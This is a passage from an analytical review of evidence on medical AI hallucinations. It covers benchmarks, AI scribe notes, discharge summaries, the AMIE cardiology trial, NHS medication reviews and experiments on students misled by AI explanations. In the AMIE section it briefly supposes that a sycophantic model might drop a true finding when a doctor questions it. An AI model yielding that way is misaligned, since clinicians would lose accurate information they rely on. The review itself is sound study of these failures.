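Such judgements are hard to make consistently, though. The team had seven annotators with medical training read models' answers about 20 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. On a scale from 0 to 1, their agreement was 0.27 on the type of hallucination and 0.35 on the level of clinical risk. In one case, GPT-4o set out the history of a patient with leg weakness, bruising and teeth that had fallen out. One annotator objected that the model had left out a gastric bypass operation six years earlier, which helped explain the illness. Another faulted its handling of two earlier visits, and a third thought it had put findings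 at the wrong points in the timeline. Many other teams would count an omission like the missing operation separately from hallucinations.

In the same exercise, the hallucination rate depended heavily on the model. When putting events in order, GPT-4o had a rate of 24.6% and o1 had a rate of 0.25%, although OpenAI released both models in 2024. These rates do not describe the models of late 2026.

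### The survey of 70 clinicians

The team also ran an online survey in late 2024. According to its summary, 91.8% of 70 clinicians had encountered medical hallucinations and 84.7% thought they could harm patients.

Only 23 of the 75 participants were physicians, which weakens the sample. The others included 29 medical researchers, 15 data scientists or analysts and five biomedical engineers. Forty participants used AI tools every day, so they had more chances to meet an error than occasional users.

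The percentages are also puzzling, since neither is a possible share of 70 people. A breakdown of the answers probably explains the second. Of the 59 people who rated the impact of the hallucinations they had met, nine saw none, 22 called it low, 21 moderate, five high and two very high. The 50 who saw any impact make up 84.7% of the 59, so the figure for potential harm may include 22 people who thought the impact was low. The survey is reasonable evidence that professionals who use these tools often run into errors, but it can't show how common the errors are or how many clinicians worry about them.

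### One invented detail in every case

A model can also make errors because the user gives it false information. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one invented laboratory test, physical or radiological sign, or disease. After physicians checked the cases, the researchers gave them to six models under three conditions: standard settings, a prompt designed to reduce hallucination, and a temperature of zero. They counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

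Hallucination rates ranged from 50% to 82%. The cautionary prompt lowered them considerably, but setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. The temperature result is unsurprising, because if a case presents a fictitious test as real, the most likely continuation may well be a discussion of its result.

Later in 2025, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5 (*New Model, Old Risks?*). It accepted the invented detail more often than GPT-4o had, but the warning was far more effective with GPT-5.

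| Model | Standard prompt | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the six original models | 66% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 65% | 7.67% |

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* had reported "significant advances in reducing hallucinations". The two results are compatible because a model can make fewer errors of its own and still accept an error in the question.

For the same reason, 65% is not GPT-5's everyday error rate. Every vignette contained a falsehood, and most real questions presumably don't. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 notes contain an invented or garbled finding. A model that accepts 65% of them would elaborate on 65 notes, or 0.65% of the total. With the cautionary prompt, the number would fall to about eight. The overall error rate would also include errors on the other 9,900 notes, which this test doesn't measure.

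False premises are still a realistic hazard, since a doctor may mishear a drug's name, an old mistake may pass from one record to the next, and a student may misremember a clinical sign. *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the Mount Sinai hospital system's statement on the first study, proposes building tools that spot dubious input and keeping human oversight central.

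The cautionary prompt may also lead a model to dispute genuine but unusual details, such as a rare antibody test. If every test case contains a fabrication, the test can't measure how often the model would wrongly challenge an entirely true case.

Other studies have found the same weakness using different kinds of false information. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MHB*, included fabricated medical data and non-existent guidelines in their benchmark of complex clinical tasks. Claude-4-Sonnet had the lowest hallucination rate, 29.1%, and some open models exceeded 57%. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* summarises a follow-up by Omar's group, which found that larger models tended to be less susceptible to misinformation, though with exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5 and Claude-4-Sonnet, so these rates are better evidence that the weakness exists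 than of how common it is now.

### References that don't exist and references that don't support the claim

The best-known figure on invented references comes from the early days of ChatGPT. In KevinMD's *AI isn't hallucinating, it's fabricating, and that's a problem* (2025), the psychiatrist Muhamad Aly Rifai cites a study in which 47% of AI-generated medical citations were fake. Early chatbots had to write references from memory, but a tool that searches first can copy a paper's details from the page it finds, so 47% is no longer a fair estimate for such tools.

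When a model can search, the papers it cites usually exist, but they may not support the sentences that cite them. *Generating Medical Errors*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), describes an early test of this problem. The researchers found that even the most advanced models of the time often failed to support their answers with the sources they cited. Retrieval improved the results but was "no panacea". One answer cited a genuine page about defibrillators but failed to distinguish between types of defibrillator, which matters because newer biphasic devices use lower currents.

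A checker who looks only for fake papers will miss real papers that don't support the claims they are cited for. If an answer makes ten claims, each citing one real paper, and three of those papers don't support their claims, then 30% of the claims are unsupported even though none of the references is invented.

The harm also depends on what the model invents. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models, 45 of which named something that does not exist. They checked citations against PubMed and CrossRef, a registry of publications, and sorted the errors by severity. They argue that an ordinary hallucination rate counts a made-up citation the same as a made-up treatment protocol, although a clinician who acted on them would do very different things.

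### Recent models on clinical cases

On some tests, graders find almost no hallucinations in recent models' responses. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports two rounds of testing on stroke care. In October 2025, OpenAI's o3 gave nine responses containing hallucinations and GPT-5 gave two. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model GLM-5.1 gave none.

A model that makes no errors in a limited test may not have a true error rate of zero. If it makes no errors in 100 answers, its true rate could be as high as about 3%. Models can also make mistakes that aren't hallucinations. In the June round, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had no hallucinations but made one critical mistake.

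Omissions appear to be a bigger problem for the newest models. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 tasks. To pass a task in full, a model had to make the right diagnosis, complete the necessary clinical actions and ask every essential question.

| Model | Right diagnosis | Passed in full |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 29.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 16.8% |
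| GPT-4.1 | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.4% | 0.6% |

Both columns show clear progress, but even the best model left something out in most cases. Mass General Brigham's *AI chatbot lacks clinical reasoning* describes a similar gap in a test of 21 general models. The researchers revealed 29 published cases to the models step by step, as a doctor would encounter them. The models were good at the final diagnosis, but each failed more than 80% of the time to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis, the list of conditions to consider before settling on one. A doctor who sees only the correct final diagnosis wouldn't know if the model had skipped a dangerous alternative.

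OpenAI built the test *HealthBench Professional* from tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT. It covers consultations about care, writing and documentation, and medical research. For each example, physicians write a rubric, a list of things a good answer should contain or avoid, and a grading model checks the answer against each item. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5.4 beat physicians who had unlimited time and web access. TokenFeed's *AI beats doctors at their own jobs, doctors provided the benchmark* gives the scores as 59.0 for the model and 43.7 for the physicians.

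A score of 59 doesn't mean that 41% of the answers were wrong, because an answer can lose points for leaving out something useful. OpenAI also chose the examples partly because they were difficult for its own models. The comparison with doctors needs care because OpenAI made the model, the test and the grader. Thorough written answers also tend to score well on a rubric, and busy doctors may not be used to writing them.

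In an independent comparison, researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, tested three general models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) against two services built for clinicians, UpToDate Expert AI and OpenEvidence. The clinical services scored lower, which is surprising because they draw on retrieved medical sources. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini got 97.4% of examination questions right, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On open-ended health conversations, the three general models scored between 77.0% and 88.0%, and the clinical services 62.6% and 61.3%.

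According to a news report from the medical publisher JMIR, peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the answers to these public tests during training. The researchers responded by collecting 100 real questions from physicians and having physicians judge the answers without knowing which system wrote each one. The general models again did better than the clinical services. The abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *General-purpose large language models outperform specialized clinical AI tools on medical benchmarks* (2026), adds that the clinical services did about as well on these questions as the AI Overview in Google Search.

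The new questions address the worry about training data, but the systems were tested under different conditions. The researchers typed questions into the clinical services' web pages and sent them to the general models through programming interfaces, and the two routes differ in hidden instructions, length limits and safety settings. The physicians marked completeness and clarity as well as correctness, so a short, accurate answer could lose to a long one. The study is good evidence that clinical services don't necessarily give better answers than general models, but it doesn't measure how often any of these systems hallucinates.

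### Errors that a rubric doesn't register

High scores would be more reassuring if a serious error always lowered them. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Rubrics Fail*. They took o3's answers to benchmark questions and had another model insert one error into each, leaving the rest unchanged. The 13 types of error included wrong doses, missed contraindications and fabricated evidence. The same grader then scored both versions against the same rubric.

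Many of the altered answers kept exactly the same score on the benchmarks HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. In the paper's opening illustration, a hundredfold overdose does not change the score. Twelve reviewers, most of them doctors or medical students, read 117 of the altered pairs from HealthBench. In 80.3% of their reviews, they judged the error serious enough to change the diagnosis or management.

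The physicians write the rubric before they see the answer, so they list what they expect to matter. If an item is "advises the patient to see a doctor within a week", the grader checks for that advice. A wrong dose in another paragraph gives the grader no reason to lower the score unless an item mentions the dose.

A separate experiment supports this explanation. The researchers used 490 pairs of answers, one correct and one hallucinated, and measured how often a rubric gave the correct answer the higher score, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.5. On the hardest pairs, a detailed rubric reached 0.792. When the researchers removed the items that checked specific facts, this figure fell to 0.662, and the share of ties rose from 3.6% to 39%.

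Developers have begun to use rubric scores to train models as well as to test them. Such training does not penalize an error that no rubric item covers, just as ordinary benchmark scoring does not penalize a confident guess.

### Records, prescriptions and images

Models did poorly in early tests of summarising medical records, though this should be easier than recalling facts because the right answer is in the text. In one test, researchers examined 50 summaries of medical records by Llama-3, an open model from Meta (MedCity News, 2024). They found 271 inconsistencies about medical events, 53 cases of incorrect reasoning and one error of chronology, an average of 6.5 errors per summary. Llama-3 is now several generations old, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models.

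Newer models still add things that aren't in the source, at least when it is difficult to read. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tests how well they transcribe Indian outpatient prescriptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented about 3.1 entries per run and Claude Opus 5 about 3.7. Most of these entries concerned clinical or administrative details, but roughly 25% to 30% were in the medicines category, or almost one per run for each model.

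The benchmark also covers fields that the prescription had left blank. Gemini left 82.9% of them empty and Claude 79.4%, so Gemini filled in about one in six and Claude about one in five when they should have abstained. A pharmacist could catch an invented entry by comparing the transcript with the original, but not from the transcript alone.

Models appear to have even more trouble with images. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested them on interpreting chest X-rays. Keyword-matching software flagged hallucinations in 71.1% of GPT-5.1's outputs and 71.2% of Gemini 3 Flash's, though this crude method can misread a carefully worded sentence. When a language model judged severity, between 36.4% and 80.2% of outputs, depending on the model tested, had at least one hallucination with direct clinical impact. These rates are far above those for written questions, so a model's performance on text is a poor guide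 to how well it reads scans.

### What retrieval and automatic checks leave uncorrected

Each remedy reduces only some kinds of error. Retrieval helps most when the model's information is missing or outdated, as it may be for a new guideline or the dose of a rarely used drug. It helps less with the errors in causal and temporal reasoning that the physicians found in the 2025 comparison. In that team's experiments, one version of Gemini performed best with internet search, but search helped DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini less. The researchers also noted that retrieved material was less useful when a model could not easily reconcile it with what it had learned.

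The same team's review of earlier work describes a more targeted method, which inserts verified identifiers for each drug into the prompt. This reduced errors about dosage and formulation by 33%, so about two-thirds of them remained.

Another approach is to check the answer after the model writes it. Sampling several answers and comparing them can catch arbitrary errors but misses those that a model repeats. Farrow and colleagues tried two alternatives. Adding rubric items for known types of error made those errors easier to detect, but someone had to anticipate them. Checking statements against retrieved sources caught some errors that the rubrics had missed. Both methods also flagged original answers, which had no inserted errors. Some of those flags may have been correct, since a model had written the original answers too, but others were probably false alarms.

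False alarms matter more as models improve. Suppose a checker catches 80% of a model's false statements and wrongly flags 10% of its true ones. If 20 of every 100 statements are false, the checker raises 24 flags, 16 of them correct. If only two are false, the same checker raises about 11 flags, fewer than two of them correct. A clinician using it would then spend most of their checking time on true statements, and may reasonably start to ignore the flags.

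## Observation in clinical use: how errors reach records and patients

A model's false statement usually has to get past several people before it affects a patient's treatment. Such errors are still especially hazardous in medicine because clinicians act on other people's records of consultations they did not attend, and often copy parts of an old record into a new one. A single false line can therefore influence decisions for years.

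### From a draft note to a treatment

In a hypothetical case, a 72-year-old woman with high blood pressure sees her doctor about palpitations. The doctor tells her the cause may be atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can lead to strokes, and orders an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. An AI scribe, software that records the consultation and drafts the note, adds the line "ECG: atrial fibrillation" even though the ECG hasn't been done yet.

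The doctor who signs the note was in the room, so nobody is better placed to stop the error. The main obstacle is time. At the end of a busy day, the line looks plausible because the doctor did mention both an ECG and atrial fibrillation. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians filed 104 of 494 AI-drafted notes (21.1%) unchanged. Some of those notes presumably needed no changes, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors got through.

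A trial in a paediatric emergency department gives a better idea of which errors doctors catch before signing. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomised 153 children to a conventional discharge document or one drafted by a model, and analysed 117 of them. Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

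An abbreviation such as "MS" can stand for multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis or morphine sulfate. A wrong expansion is harder to notice than an extra sentence because it appears where the reader expects to see something. The researchers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, but only 58 documents were AI-assisted, so the true rate could still be as high as about 5%.

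A well-written draft may also attract less scrutiny. In *Evaluating hospital course summarization*, a study at NYU Langone, residents had ten minutes to review a patient's record and three minutes to edit a pair of summaries. A physician had written one and a model the other, and the residents did not know which was which. They changed a smaller share of the AI summaries, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in those summaries.

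If the woman's doctor overlooks the false line, it enters the record above the doctor's signature. A month later, a second doctor reads it and reasons correctly from a false premise. A woman of her age with atrial fibrillation and high blood pressure would normally be offered an anticoagulant to prevent a stroke. The second doctor could catch the error by looking for the ECG tracing and finding none, or by asking the woman about the test. Checking the original conversation is harder because the clinic may have deleted the recording.

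The next reader of a record may also be a model. HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026) describes a test of nine models on real discharge summaries, each with one fabricated recommendation added. One recommendation told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models frequently repeated such advice. In Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the study's first author, Mahmud Omar, suggests that hospitals use the dataset to measure how often a model passes on a lie.

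Services that answer clinical questions are starting to read patients' charts. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026) reports that in December OpenEvidence offered US practices a free version that connects to their record systems. The announcement contained no data on accuracy or patient outcomes. If the second doctor asked such a service about stroke prevention, it could give sound advice for a condition the woman may not have.

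The doctor prescribes apixaban, an anticoagulant, and a pharmacist checks the prescription against the record. The dose suits the patient's age and kidney function, nothing interacts with her other drugs, and the record contains a reason for the treatment. This kind of check is likely to catch a tenfold overdose but unlikely to catch an invented diagnosis. Talking to the patient would help more, because she knows that nobody has told her the result of an ECG.

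Software checks have the same weakness. An alert that compares a new drug with the patient's recorded conditions relies on those conditions being right. Some false lines in the record would even prevent an alert. Wael Salloum, co-founder of the clinical AI firm Mendel, told MDedge in 2024 that his company had seen summaries with "no known drug allergies" for patients who had allergies. Digital tools can still make prescribing safer. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (2026) reports a meta-analysis of 74 randomised trials in primary care, in which measures of safe prescribing practice were 46% more likely to improve with the tools than in the control groups.

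The value of later checks depends on what the readers can see. Suppose models put 1,000 invented findings into draft notes and the signing doctors remove 80% of them, roughly as in the paediatric trial. If the next doctor and the pharmacist each catch half of the findings that reach them, 50 affect treatment. If both rely on the record alone and catch none, all 200 remaining findings affect treatment. A second reader who opens the original test result may therefore prevent more harm than several who read only the note.

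### How many notes and summaries contain errors

Asgari and colleagues produced one of the most detailed counts of errors in AI-written consultation notes. In 18 experiments, most testing different prompts and workflows, they used GPT-4 to generate 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. The researchers called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

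| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

The researchers emphasise that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. The omission rate also looks low because it is calculated as a share of all sentences in the transcript, including greetings and small talk that no doctor would write down.

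Fabrications made up 43% of the hallucinations. Another 30% were negations of something clinically relevant. An example would be a note that recorded "no chest pain" for a patient who had described chest pain. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that colleagues and patients use to know what to do next.

The design of the tool made a large difference. Revising the prompt reduced major hallucinations in 25 notes from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. There were 25 major hallucinations when the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, even though that step seems like a sensible precaution. The overall figure of 1.47% averages the results of good and bad designs.

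All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software. They refined their prompts on a small set of transcripts, so the best results may not carry over to new consultations. The study also used GPT-4, which is several generations old.

Rates from other studies look far higher, partly because of what the researchers counted. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), GPT-4 summarised 100 real emergency visits. Of the summaries, 42% contained a hallucination, 47% left out something clinically relevant and 33% had no errors.

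The 42% is a share of summaries, while the 1.47% is a share of sentences. Asgari and colleagues' notes averaged 29 sentences. If each sentence had an independent 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, about 35% of the notes would have at least one. Errors probably cluster in some notes, which would make the true share lower, but the two studies' results are still much closer than 42% and 1.47% appear.

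Most errors in the emergency summaries were unlikely to do much damage. Reviewers gave the errors an average score of 0.57 for potential harm on a scale up to 7, and only three scored 4 or more, the level at which permanent harm becomes possible. Few studies assess harm. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting such research, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation, only one of which analysed the risks to patients.

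A 2026 preprint from Mount Sinai examined a summary feature already built into health records from Epic, a large supplier of record systems. Yesil Science summarises the results in *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026). The feature generated 706 summaries for 445 patient encounters in seven hospitals. The researchers built an AI detector that split each summary into small factual statements. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements in 671 summaries, or about seven out of 60 in an average summary.

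The detector agreed with physicians on 96.95% of statements. The true hallucination rate would be about 9% if every disagreement was a false alarm and about 15% if every one was a missed hallucination. The test covered only five summaries, too few to rule out a wider range. The rate also counts a wrong date and a wrong diagnosis equally.

The tool drew on an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so it may have missed less than 94% of the information, but the summary would omit any important fact that appeared only in notes it did not use. When the tool generated a summary again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors looking after the same patient could therefore start from different accounts.

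Hospitals now use these tools so often that even rare harm would matter. According to The State of AI, which cites the trade publication Healthcare Dive, Epic's chart-summary feature was running more than 16 million times a month by February 2026. If one summary in 100,000 led to an injury, there would be more than 160 injuries a month.

Much of the evidence on AI scribes comes from the clinicians who use them. In the study of 494 notes, clinicians rated about 85% of the notes 4 or 5 out of 5 for accuracy and gave 23 notes (4.7%) one of the two lowest scores. (The paper's text gives 86.6% for the higher ratings, but the counts in its table add up to 84.6%.) These ratings reflect only the errors that clinicians noticed.

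Clinicians can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot of a tool that drafts discharge summaries. More than 65% of the physicians thought it saved time, and nearly a third estimated the saving at over 15 minutes per summary, according to TechTarget. The measured saving averaged 2.9 minutes.

epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026) reports that physicians in a pilot used AI-generated text in 57% of 384 discharges. Of 100 summaries with detailed safety feedback, 88 had no potential for harm and one had the potential for moderate harm. Missing details remained the main concern.

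### Errors in notes that clinicians write themselves

Notes written by clinicians contain errors too. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) reports that 22 senior physicians compared the two kinds of summary for 100 hospital stays, without knowing which was which, and rated their overall quality about the same. The model's summaries had more omissions and inaccuracies, but the researchers, quoted by Healthcare Innovation, say the physicians' summaries were just as likely to contain hallucination-type errors.

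The researchers suggest that some of the physicians' unsupported statements may be true. A physician may remember something about the patient that nobody put in the notes and add it to the summary. A reviewer who has only the notes would count it as unsupported. This explanation doesn't apply to a model's additions, because a model has no such memory of the patient.

Asgari and colleagues also asked clinicians to write notes from the consultation transcripts. The clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's but fewer omissions. An earlier study they cite found an average of one error and four omissions in each human-written note. GPT-4's notes averaged 0.4 hallucinated sentences and 3.8 omitted ones, although the two teams counted errors differently.

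Comparisons in emergency medicine have had mixed results. In *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, from 2024, model-written notes scored 4.52 out of 5 for correctness and 4.06 for patient safety, compared with 4.90 and 4.50 for physicians' notes. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, a more recent blinded study, the models did better than physicians on accuracy, completeness and usefulness, though the task was easier in one respect because each summary was a single line.

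Physicians who edit a model's draft can make it less complete. JUCM describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases with and without a model's draft. Their notes scored 4.20 out of 5 for correctness without the draft and 4.38 with it. But the unedited drafts scored 4.34 for completeness and the edited notes 4.23, so the physicians seem to have cut some details that the reviewers wanted.

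### What cardiologists caught in the AMIE trial

A mistake in a diagnosis or treatment plan can matter more than one in a summary. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, on the records of 107 real patients with suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists assessed each case, one with AMIE's help and one without. The assisted cardiologist could read AMIE's assessment and ask it questions in a chat. Specialists judged both cardiologists' assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

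The cardiologists reported a hallucination of likely clinical significance in seven of the 107 cases (6.5%) and no hallucination in 98. In one reported hallucination, AMIE described excessive muscular ridges in the heart's main pumping chamber, which the imaging report did not mention. In others, it assumed a patient's sex or confused measurements of the aorta taken at rest with those taken during exercise. Some reported hallucinations were diagnoses the cardiologist disagreed with, and these may be differences of opinion.

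When a cardiologist asked about the muscular ridges, AMIE correctly responded that the report contained no such finding. This is useful, but a sycophantic model might also withdraw a true finding when a doctor questions it, so it is safer to open the imaging report. In another case, AMIE wrote that one of two measurements of heart function must be wrong. A cardiologist checked the chart and found that both were right, because the patient had been treated between the tests.

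| Specialists' judgement of the final assessments | Cardiologist alone | Cardiologist with AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a clinically significant error | 24.3% | 13.1% |
| Left out important content | 37.4% | 17.8% |

The cardiologists assisted by AMIE made about half as many errors as the others, despite its hallucinations. A tool that sometimes invents findings can still improve care if it prevents more errors than it introduces and a competent reader checks its output.

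O'Sullivan and colleagues go further and say that cardiologists identified most hallucinations. The trial can't establish this, because the count came from the cardiologists and leaves out any they missed. Some of the errors in the 13.1% may have come from AMIE.

The setting was also favourable, because the cardiologists were working on past cases rather than treating patients and had the original scans and test reports at hand. In a crowded clinic they might check less. The researchers do not consider such systems ready for safe deployment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since outperformed.

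### Medication reviews on NHS records

A study of medication reviews suggests that false facts are only a small part of the problem. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, gave OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b the coded records of 277 patients in north-west England, but no access to drug references. An experienced clinician then judged the problems the model identified and the changes it proposed.

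The model flagged all 206 patients who had a problem, and 12 of the 71 who had none. But it got everything right, including what to do, for only 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%). The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, so this percentage would probably be higher for ordinary patients.

Of the 178 failures identified, only 25 (14%) were factual errors. Five of these concerned what a medicine contained. Monomil XL is a brand of isosorbide mononitrate, a drug for angina. The model mistook it for a product containing the blood thinner clopidogrel in one case, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. The theory of rare facts predicts such varied wrong answers about an obscure brand name, and a lookup in a drug database could prevent them.

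The other 153 failures were mostly poor judgement, and many would not count as hallucinations. One 80-year-old woman with heart failure and frailty had stopped four heart medicines nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all of them, which might have suited a younger patient. Another patient was taking 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg doses of ramipril to make up 3.75 mg, which no single tablet provides. The model recommended stopping the smaller dose as a duplicate.

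The clinician also estimated what would happen if someone followed the wrong advice without checking it. About 48% of the failures would cause no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. One failure could cause severe harm because the model recommended stopping verapamil immediately, without recognising that the patient needed it to control their heart rate.

These judgements came from one clinician, who saw the model's output before forming an opinion. To test whether this mattered, the researchers ran the model ten times on each patient. Its flags varied so much between runs that the researchers would have expected the clinician to agree with it in at most 87.8% of cases. The clinician agreed in 95.7%, which suggests that the output influenced even an expert whose only task was to evaluate it.

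Patients who don't get an imperfect AI review of their medication won't always get a good human one instead. Normand and colleagues note that the NHS lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews. They cite estimates that medication errors contribute to between 1,700 and 22,000 deaths a year in the UK, a range too wide for the problem to have been measured well.

In a trial at 15 clinics in Nairobi, a system based on GPT-4o acted as a safety net for clinicians during real consultations. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with access to it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without. The researchers detected no case in which its advice caused harm, but they found no significant difference between the groups in how patients said they were doing soon afterwards.

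### What a single case can show

Patients can also act on a chatbot's answer without consulting anyone. In 2025, doctors in Seattle described a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had wanted to remove chloride from his diet and, after consulting ChatGPT, had spent three months replacing table salt with sodium bromide bought online. He had bromide poisoning, which can cause paranoia and hallucinations in the psychiatric sense.

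The doctors never saw the man's conversation, so it isn't clear that the chatbot hallucinated. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, which can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning. The answer had a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. If the man saw something similar, the main failure was a missing warning rather than a false statement.

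The case shows that such an injury can happen when no doctor or pharmacist checks the answer before the patient acts on it. It can't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and came to no harm. It also can't show that the man would have stayed well without ChatGPT, since he had already decided to give up chloride.

Case reports are also more likely to describe unusual injuries that doctors can trace to a chatbot. If the woman with the invented ECG result had a serious bleed, her doctors would probably record it as a known side effect of apixaban. They would have no obvious reason to look for the false line in her notes.

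## Experiments on whether clinicians and students notice the errors

The AMIE trial could count only the hallucinations that its cardiologists noticed. In an experiment, researchers know in advance which answers are wrong, so they can also count the errors that readers miss. Most of these experiments use vignettes (short written patient cases) and compare people's answers after they see right advice, wrong advice or none.

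### What an explanation does to a reader's answer

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to three groups of 37. The students had finished their foundational courses but had not started their main clinical rotations. They answered 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. One group saw no explanations, one saw correct AI-generated explanations, and one saw misleading explanations of similar length and format. The misleading explanations often had true premises but a false conclusion.

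The results below come from Solan (2026), in *Study*, a news report on the unedited version that the journal released early.

| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Average confidence (3-point scale) | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |
| Share of wrong answers that matched the option promoted by the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |

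The last row shows that the misleading explanations steered students toward a particular wrong answer rather than just confusing them. In the misleading group, about 64% of all answers were the exact error that the explanation promoted, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. For the most persuasive explanations, 82% of students chose the promoted option, compared with 42% for the less persuasive ones.

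Correct and misleading explanations raised students' confidence by about the same amount. Students who saw correct explanations were more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. Those who saw misleading explanations were about equally confident in both, so they could no longer rely on doubt to decide which answers to check.

Teng and colleagues conclude that, for these students and this task, the harm from false explanations is larger and more robust than the benefit from correct ones. The lack of a clear benefit is puzzling, because students who followed bad explanations so readily should have gained a lot from following good ones. They also seem to have had plenty of room to improve. If the questions had five options, as licensing questions often do, guessing alone would give 20%, which suggests the students knew very little of the material. Perhaps the correct explanations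 pointed less clearly to an option than the false ones did.

Other trials have found a benefit. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students made better diagnoses with a model's help. That trial used only three cases, all with characteristic features, and staff made sure students entered all the case information.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured gains and losses in one experiment, using real advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student worked through 15 prescribing cases, each with five possible drugs, for a total of 3,855 decisions. For each case, the student divided 100 points among the drugs, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and then divided the points again. About half the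 students also saw an explanation. GPT-4o's advice was right for 73.4% of the question bank, while the students averaged 61.7% on similar questions without help.

| Average share of points on the right drug after the advice | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, all students | 87.4% | 93.7% |
| AI wrong, all students | 14.3% | 9.4% |
| AI right, student's first choice wrong | 74.6% | 88.4% |
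| AI wrong, student's first choice right | 35.7% | 21.3% |

Explanations made students follow the advice more closely, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was usually right, the net effect was a gain of 3.3 percentage points. Students who had chosen the right drug before seeing the advice lost the most.

Part of that loss is the price of listening to an adviser who is usually right. Suppose a student gives the right drug 60 points and each of the other four 10, and the AI then recommends one of the wrong drugs. Suppose also that the student knows the AI is right 73% of the time and that its errors fall evenly on the other four drugs, 6.75% each. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, weights the options as follows:

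- recommended drug: 10 × 0.73 = 7.3
- right drug: 60 × 0.0675 = 4.05
- the other three drugs together: 30 × 0.0675 = 2.03

Dividing each figure by the total gives a probability of 55% for the wrong drug that was recommended and 30% for the right one. A perfectly rational student would therefore switch to the wrong drug too.

Khanna and colleagues used the same formula in reverse to infer how accurate each student thought the AI was. When the advice was wrong, students without an explanation revised their answers as if the AI were right 75.8% of the time, which is close to its actual accuracy. Students with an explanation revised theirs as if it were right 79.2% of the time.

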